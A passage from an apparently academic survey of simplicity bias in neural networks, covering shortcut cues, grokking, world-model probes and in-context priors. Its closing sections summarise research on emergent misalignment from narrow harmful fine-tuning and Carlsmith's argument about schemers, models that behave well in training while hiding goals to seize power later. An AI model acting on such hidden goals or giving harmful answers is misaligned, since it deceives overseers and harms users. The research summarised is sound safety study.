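Marty and colleagues tested their theory on small pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The examples came from two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions of the task also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the picture. Each environment had its own set of watermark patterns. A watermark alone carries no information about the digit, but it identifies the environment, and the colour then shows whether the digit is at least 5.

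Scenario A had no watermark, and three quarters of the examples came from the same environment. Colour therefore indicated the correct label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape always did. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more.

In scenario B, more data made the networks less robust. Half of the examples came from each environment, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so reading the digit gave the right label only 85 per cent of the time. A network could always get the right label by combining colour and watermark, but only if it had memorised 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. The networks relied on the digit most at an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which helped on examples from the same two environments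 but would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

A network may therefore use the reliable rule only within a limited range of dataset sizes. In the invented example above, suppose a third rule uses watermarks and requires 3,000 bits plus 0.01 bits per example. Its total falls below the reliable rule's after 2,000 / 0.01 = 200,000 examples, so a learner would use the reliable rule only between 5,000 and 200,000 examples.

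Whether simplicity bias helps under distribution shift thus depends on which cue is simpler, the reliable one or the unreliable one. This may be why studies disagree. Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias could explain failures under both distribution shift and adversarial attack. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the bias in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Versions with a stronger simplicity bias did better under distribution shift but worse against direct adversarial attacks.

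Marty and colleagues repeated their experiment with different amounts of label noise, mixtures of environments and numbers of watermarks. For each version, they compared the predicted switching point with the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. But the networks changed gradually, while the theory implies a sudden switch because each of its candidate models uses only one type of cue.

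The agreement is impressive but less surprising than it looks, because the researchers measured each cue's description length by training the same kind of network with the other cues shuffled. A network that learns colour quickly when colour is the only useful cue will probably also learn it quickly when the digit is useful too. The theory also accounts for the trade-off between learning speed and accuracy, and it predicts a specific dataset size at which the network switches cues. But the result does not show that networks favour short descriptions in a sense independent of how they learn.

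The test was also narrow. It used one small network with two hidden layers, because measuring the costs means training a new network for every dataset size. The task was semi-synthetic. The digits were real handwriting, but the researchers added the colours and watermarks and could shuffle each cue without changing the others. In most real data, cues overlap and each predicts the label only partly, so a network may do best by combining them. This method calculates a switching point from costs that can be measured only when the cues are separate, and the dispute over texture and shape shows how hard it is to separate even two familiar cues in photographs.

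## Experiments on one general rule versus many special ones

A network that switches from colour to shape swaps one general rule for another. But a network can also fit its training data with many special rules that each cover a few cases. To find out whether networks learn the general rule or many special ones, researchers use tasks where they already know the general rule, such as arithmetic, board games and planetary orbits.

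### 12,769 sums or one procedure

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 50 + 60 gives 110, but 100 + 20 gives 7 because the count starts again after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. Because a + b equals b + a, a learner could store just 6,441 entries, or about 44,000 bits. The procedure "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" covers the whole table. Even if it took 1,000 bits to state, it would be shorter than a list of answers for any training set of at least 147 sums.

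A network trained on part of the table can store the answers it has seen or learn something equivalent to the procedure. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, both solutions fit the training data, but only the procedure gives the right answers for the rest of the table.

In 2021, Power and colleagues found that networks often learn many special rules first and one general rule later. Accuracy on the training sums reaches 100 per cent while accuracy on unseen sums stays near chance. After a long stretch of training with no visible progress, accuracy on unseen sums also climbs to 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

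Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what the network computes after grokking. It converts each number into an angle, so that 7 becomes 7/113 of a full turn, and adds the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The sum 100 + 20 gives 120/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 7/113, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. In practice the network uses several multiples of these angles at once. The same mechanism handles all 12,769 sums, so this is a clear case of unification. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and a similar periodic structure in diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

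### Why the general algorithm wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the best-tested explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They trained small transformers with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Even after the network gets every training sum right, training continues to raise the scores of the correct answers, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

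Test loss falls later than training loss, a delay called grokking, if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, so there was no grokking.

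A general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one only if there is enough data. The memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general circuit can stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough real sums for the general circuit to replace the memorising one almost completely. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

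There is therefore a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than using the general rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they got every sum right, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, even though the smaller dataset was consistent with the general rule. As they had predicted, the remaining accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly settled at an intermediate accuracy, including one at 83 per cent.

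This reversal, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, is strong evidence that these networks do not favour unification for its own sake. They already had the general algorithm, and further training replaced it once a list required smaller weights. The courier's choice between a price list and a formula was similar, but measured in bits. The two measures put the switch at different points. The procedure takes fewer bits than the list from 147 sums at the latest, whereas the networks needed more than a thousand sums.

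Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, which their explanation does not cover. They suggested that gradient descent's tendency toward small weights might have the same effect. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then abruptly stops, because rounding errors in the step that turns scores into probabilities reduce the gradients for many examples to zero. So weight decay can seem essential to grokking partly because computer arithmetic has limited precision.

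*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of the memorising and general solutions. All 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked. Consistent with the law, in tests with modulus 97, memorising multiplication took much larger weights than memorising addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. On another task, in which only a few of the input bits matter, the memorising solution was not larger, and training and test accuracy rose together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained on only 20 per cent of the sums because the delay disappears with larger shares. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), matching the architecture to the symmetries of addition also shortened or removed the delay. Networks can therefore learn a general rule without a long period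 of memorisation first.

A network can also keep both kinds of solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cites studies in which general and memorising subnetworks coexisted, and others in which networks generalised well despite some wrong training labels. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden switch requires that there be no solutions between the general and memorising ones, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency. On such tasks, a patchwork of special rules might predict unseen cases almost perfectly, and we could then no longer tell from test accuracy whether a network had learned the general rule.

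### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this situation. The test measures whether a foundation model, which is a pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks, generalises as if it had learned a particular world model. They define a world model as a set of states and a mapping from each input to a state. In the board game Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board. Different sequences can lead to the same board.

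The inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Choose a world model to test for.
2. Create a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, for example by assigning 0 or 1 to each board at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random outputs and a fresh copy each time. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
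5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and two inputs with different states should often get different ones. The probe scores these separately, on scales where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicts 0 would get a perfect score on the first. The probe measures which inputs the model treats as equivalent when the data leave it a choice, which is very close to the definition of an inductive bias. It does not measure accuracy, because the small datasets leave many outputs undetermined.

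Physical states, such as a planet's position and velocity, vary continuously, so the probe measures how well the prediction for one input can be calculated from the prediction for another. It then compares the result with that of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state.

### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns this more general law.

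They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

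For the probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies, however, often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted strength of the force. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies. Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

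| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas omit distance, and none includes both masses and distance. The regression method did not cause these errors, because it recovered Newton's law for all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of an oracle that is given the true states and averages the most similar examples.

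Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the transformer does not follow Newton's law. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. If the network's predictions fit no short formula, symbolic regression will probably return a different bad formula for each sample. The five laws therefore show that no single law unifies the predictions, but they do not show that the network has five separate mechanisms.

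In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions along each of five orbits and the force at ten of them. Most of their estimates of the force at the remaining positions were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test does not show whether the models could have used Newton's law if asked.

### Othello and positions on a line

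Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on Othello and on a simpler task in which a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line with up to five positions. They tested transformers, two older designs that read sequences one step at a time (RNN and LSTM), and two versions of a newer design called Mamba. The networks' top predictions were nearly always legal moves, yet their probe scores were well below 1. The table shows the scores for Othello and the five-position line.

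| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks scored well on the line when it had only two positions, but their scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. In Othello, the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Predicting the next legal move never requires distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, so the networks seem to have learned mainly the distinctions they needed for that task.

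However, pretraining can teach a network about the board even when its probe score is low. When the task was to say which player had more tiles, a pretrained transformer reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained on the task from scratch. Yet the untrained transformer had the better probe score for telling different boards apart, 0.84 compared with 0.62. The probe detects departures from the exact world model, and a network can learn a lot that is useful without matching that model closely.

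### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. The best linear readout of position had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. The network needs a planet's precise position to work out its distance from the sun, and it needs that distance to work out the force.

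They therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. At first this made long forecasts worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this, and the new networks then predicted orbits better than networks using tokens.

But the new networks still did not find Newton's law when given 100 past positions. The size and shape of the ellipse could be read from their internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When the networks were given only the last two positions, the force could be read more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first solution Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

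A network that is given only a planet's last two positions has to calculate the acceleration to predict the next position well, and in these simulations acceleration and force are the same up to a constant factor. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 time units. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). It actually arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 towards the sun is the acceleration times 0.2². Shortening the network's memory works like a restriction bias, because it removes the alternative of fitting an ellipse.

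The Keplerian solution is also unified, since one rule about ellipses covers every orbit in the dataset. The networks with longer memory, which learned this solution, made more accurate forecasts, so someone choosing by prediction error would have picked Kepler. Newton's law is more unified only when other situations are included, such as three bodies that attract one another. Whether a solution counts as unified thus depends on the range of cases it has to cover.

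These results show that one transformer's failure does not mean that transformers in general cannot represent Newtonian forces. But the new networks might still fail Vafa and colleagues' test, which checks whether a network relies on the force in a new task, because Liu and colleagues only read the force from the networks' activity. The orbits were also simpler, with a single planet and the same gravitational strength throughout. And Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they limited the memory to two positions.

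### What the data can and cannot reveal

*The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises the concern that fine-tuning may damage the knowledge the probe is meant to measure. This matters if we want to know what the pretrained network represents, but less if we want to know how it will generalise once adapted. On Othello, at least, the amount of fine-tuning made little difference. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 after 100 steps, and 0.78 and 0.59 after 10.

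The data can also fit more than one law, so that no learner could determine from them which is correct. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, imagine an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, and a spring-like pull, which grows in proportion to distance, can produce the same circular motion. We could not tell which law is at work even from an endless, perfect recording of that motion, so predicting it perfectly is no evidence for either law over the other. If we instead release the object from rest at distance 2, the initial acceleration is 0.25 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like pull. This one experiment would distinguish the two laws, which no number of repetitions of the first could do.

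Vafa and colleagues' orbits had many shapes and sizes, so they did not have this gap, but those in the main simulation contained almost no information about the planets' masses, which affect the force. A planet's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, and in this simulation the planets did not attract one another and the sun barely moved. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit when they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The probe results were still poor, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r. Missing information about mass therefore does not seem to explain the failure.

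### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these experiments, a wrong answer on some test could in principle reveal the patchwork. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that give the same answer to every possible input but work differently inside. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows all its outputs.

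One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15 variants. The networks that produced the pictures could gain new units over the generations. One lineage led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then used SGD to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

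In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can move the mouth up or down or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the copy distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it encodes one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

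These networks compute the same function, so prior probability and the complexity proxies, which depend only on the function, cannot distinguish them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations like theirs as equivalent on observations but different under intervention. Kumar and colleagues expect the difference to matter when a network learns something new, because improving one copy of a concept would not improve the others.

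The comparison does not isolate the cause. The Picbreeder network grew gradually through a series of pictures that people found interesting, whereas the copy had a fixed size and a single target, so nothing in its training favored making the skull easy to adjust. Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures in depth, and they say that SGD need not always produce fractured representations.

Kumar and colleagues have much less evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They concede that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test without examining a model's internal computation. Varma and colleagues could do this for modular addition because they knew the algorithm, and they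 counted a network as fully general if over 95 per cent of its output came from the trigonometric part. For ordinary arithmetic, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues that examined the internal computation of language models and found a collection of heuristics instead of a single algorithm.

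## How pretrained language models generalise from ambiguous examples

A network with random weights has inductive biases that come from its architecture and training algorithm. Pretraining on text gives a language model additional biases. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. The learner might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, because it continues along the number line, or that "3,4 -> 3" is, because it reuses characters from the first string. Pretraining can make one guess far more likely than the other. The pretrained model thus has a learned prior that influences how it generalises on a new task, just as the untrained network's prior influenced what it learned during pretraining.

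Researchers can study this prior without changing the model's weights by using in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the examples fit more than one rule, the rule the model follows reveals its bias.

### Prompts whose examples fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes tests in which GPT-3 models were given labelled texts with two features that predicted the labels equally well. The models were strongly biased towards using sentiment rather than superficial features such as punctuation. Written instructions and meaningful label words could shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome. By almost any measure that ignores pretraining, checking for a punctuation mark is a simpler rule than judging sentiment. So a pretrained model's bias need not be towards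 the rule that an untrained network would learn most easily.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on rules whose complexity is easier to compare. Each input was a string of five to seven bits. The simple rule copies the first bit, and the complex rule takes a majority vote among three of the bits. If those three are the second, fourth and fifth, both rules give 1 for 10011 and 0 for 01100, so a prompt of such examples is ambiguous. For 11000 the simple rule gives 1 and the complex rule gives 0, so the model's answer shows which rule it followed. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the simple rule.

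When the examples contradicted the simple rule, GPT-4's answers matched the majority vote more often. This does not show that it had learned to take a majority vote. If every label in those prompts differed from the first bit, as the paper's description implies, the rule "the opposite of the first bit" also fits all the examples and gives the correct answer to the final question. The experiment also compared only one pair of rules.

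Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of symbols to find out where such a preference comes from. In some sequences, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol (order 1), and in others they depended on the previous three (order 3). An order-3 process can reproduce any order-1 process if the two older symbols have no effect, so an order-1 sequence is consistent with both. Yet when a transformer trained on an equal mixture of the two received a new order-1 sequence, it based its predictions on the last symbol alone.

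An ideal Bayesian learner would do the same. For a sequence of length T with V different symbols, the support for order s is approximately

**log p(sequence | s) ≈ fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T**

where the fit is the log-probability that the best process of order s gives to the sequence. With two symbols, an order-1 process has 2 adjustable probabilities and an order-3 process has 8. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalty alone favours order 1 by a factor of 300³, or 27 million. If the sequence really has order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and soon outweighs the penalty, which grows only with log T.

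This calculation assumes that the learner considers both orders possible. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 sequences, the networks did not use the simpler statistics on order-1 sequences. The architecture was the same, so the preference for the simpler explanation came from the mixture of training tasks. GPT-4's preference may have a similar source, since its training text presumably contains both simple and complex patterns, but nobody outside OpenAI could vary that text to check.

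### Feeding a model's answers back to it

A prompt that fits two rules compares only those two. Iterated in-context learning aims to recover the whole prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted the method from experiments on people. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they proceeded as follows:

1. Tell GPT-4 a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
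2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the answer.
3. Ask about a man of that age in a new prompt, and repeat.

The starting age gradually stops affecting the answers, which settle into a distribution that should match the prior. For example, a learner might believe there are two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that does so 25 per cent, and give the first kind a prior probability of 90 per cent. It sees one flip, updates its beliefs, and picks a kind at random with the updated probabilities. The experimenter then flips a coin of that kind to produce the next example. Even if the first flip comes from the second kind of coin, the learner picks the first kind with a probability of 80 per cent after one step, 89 per cent after two, and 90 per cent from the third step on, which matches the prior.

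Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. In one task, about causes, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein had switched on a gene, and how many of 16 unexposed fragments had. It then estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions affected the gene. The chains settled after seven or eight steps, and the resulting prior looked similar to that of human participants, though the two were compared only by eye.

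This task can also test for a simplicity bias. Some psychologists think people expect a few strong causes rather than many weak ones. Zhu and Griffiths collected new judgements from GPT-4 and checked how well a Bayesian model predicted them with each of three priors.

| Prior in the Bayesian model | Correlation, protein promotes | Correlation, protein prevents | Error, protein promotes | Error, protein prevents |
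|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strengths equally likely | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Few, strong causes | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Prior from the chains | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The simplicity-based prior did worst on every measure, but Zhu and Griffiths fixed its strength at a value estimated from human data. At strength zero, it is the same as the prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely, so a weaker version would have fitted at least as well as that prior. The result therefore counts against a strong preference for few causes but not against a mild one.

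The method depends on how the model chooses its answers. If the coin learner always picked the more probable kind, it would pick the first kind every time, because that kind has a probability of 75 per cent even after a tail. The chain would then suggest a prior of 100 per cent. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines random and deterministic choices in language models. A related problem affects another of Zhu and Griffiths' results, in which GPT-4 saw ten coin flips at each step and estimated the coin's chance of heads. The chains drifted towards 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a prior that favours very lopsided coins. But a learner that just repeated the proportion it had last seen would drift there too, because once all ten flips came up heads, it would never see another tail.

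In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) calculate the prior that best explains the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. Their method does not use chains or assume that the model reasons in a Bayesian way. In one test, three small models had to identify how far each letter in a coded message had been shifted through the alphabet. The messages were random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Each model still favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed from model to model.

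The same mathematics applies when a model's output is used to train its successor instead of serving as the next prompt. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that, if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, repeated self-training steadily amplifies the model's prior biases. The paper's own experiments retrained the weights on natural language, and some features of the language did not change steadily in one direction.

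### Explaining data with few hypotheses

Choosing between two given rules is easier than thinking of a simple explanation. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, to explain observations about fictional categories. Each problem describes a tree of categories with some facts missing, and the model has to propose facts that would explain the observations. The categories have invented names such as "wumpus" so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of real animals.

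The researchers scored the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires only that the proposed facts explain every observation. Strong accuracy requires that they exactly match the missing facts, which the researchers treat as the simplest explanation. The quality score is the average number of times the explanations use each proposed fact, divided by the same average for the missing facts. It is zero if any observation remains unexplained.

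In an example with real animals, the missing facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. The explanations use each fact three times. Suppose a model gets the first two right but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds the unnecessary claim that all cats are hairy. Its five facts explain everything, but the explanations use them ten times in total. That is an average of two uses per fact instead of three, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67. The score therefore rewards unification as well as brevity, because a fact that covers more cases raises the score more.

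With one missing fact and the shallowest trees, all the models scored above 80 per cent on both weak and strong accuracy. In problems with several missing facts, adding one level to the tree lowered accuracy below 50 per cent for all but one of the models in the main comparison. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B, and their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. The models could therefore often find an explanation without finding the simplest one. Some answers only restated the observations as hypotheses, much as a network can memorise its training examples instead of learning a rule.

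Eight worked examples improved strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees when they came from trees of the same height, but did not help much when they came from the simplest trees. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) also found large differences between models. In a game where players see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge which others belong to it, o1-mini tended to infer rules, whereas people also relied on how similar the numbers were. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B showed no such clear pattern.

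Sun and Saparov graded the hypotheses that a model wrote, whereas the test with bits recorded how GPT-4 labelled a new case. A model's written hypothesis may not match its labels. For example, it might write that all rats and all squirrels are mammals and still label an unfamiliar rodent as a mammal. A model's general statements about simplicity are weaker evidence than either its hypotheses or its labels, because its training text contains many statements of Occam's razor, and it can reproduce that advice whatever rule it follows. An experimenter could compare a model's stated rule with its behaviour by prompting it for the rule and then testing it on a case where that rule and a simpler one give different answers.

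### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous in the same way as a prompt. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models to write insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "cause harm". *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the affected models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views. They could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, which distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak, where a user gets a model to ignore its safety training.

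Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Even a rank-1 adapter could cause it. Such an adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 table, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A very restricted change to the weights can therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly.

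In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. They also looked for ways to avoid the broad effect by adding a fine-tuning penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Such a penalty can discourage the fine-tuned model from departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. If a model can learn the narrow behaviour with this penalty, then changing the training can overcome the bias towards the broad solution seen in ordinary fine-tuning.

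One possible reason is that the narrow rule needs an extra condition. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". But length in English is a poor guide to what is simple for a pretrained network. Pretraining may have already taught the model to distinguish helpful answers from harmful ones, in which case fine-tuning only has to make the harmful ones more likely.

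In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for solutions that fitted the data equally well but did less broad damage. They found no strong examples. This fits the view that the broad solution is easier to reach, although other changes to training might still produce a narrow one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They fine-tuned six models on various harmful datasets and tested them on 822 prompts. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that prompt and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation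 between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

The answer to a single prompt is harder to predict than these correlations suggest, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation in each model, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so open-endedness may explain part of the effect.

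The format of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Reformatting datasets this way reduced measured misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also questioned earlier evidence that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that researchers can remove to make a model behave better. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

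These results suggest that models tend to learn solutions that extend beyond the training subject, but not a single rule of causing harm everywhere. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate may reflect lost ability rather than changed behaviour, and that models with similar rates can differ greatly in what they do wrong. Showing that the general solution is easier to learn therefore requires evidence of which behaviours generalised, not just a higher overall rate.

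### Whether simplicity favours hidden goals

Two different goals can also lead to the same behaviour throughout training. A model might behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has a different goal and behaves well as part of a strategy to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer and puts the probability of getting one at about 25 per cent if developers use baseline machine learning methods to train goal-directed systems capable of scheming.

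One argument for expecting schemers is that only a fairly specific set of goals would make a model behave well for the intended reasons, whereas a great many would make scheming worthwhile. If every goal is equally likely, a model that performs well is probably a schemer. This version assumes that training has no simplicity bias or any other preference among goals. Carlsmith favours a looser version, which is that we don't know the biases of training well enough to dismiss so many possible schemers.

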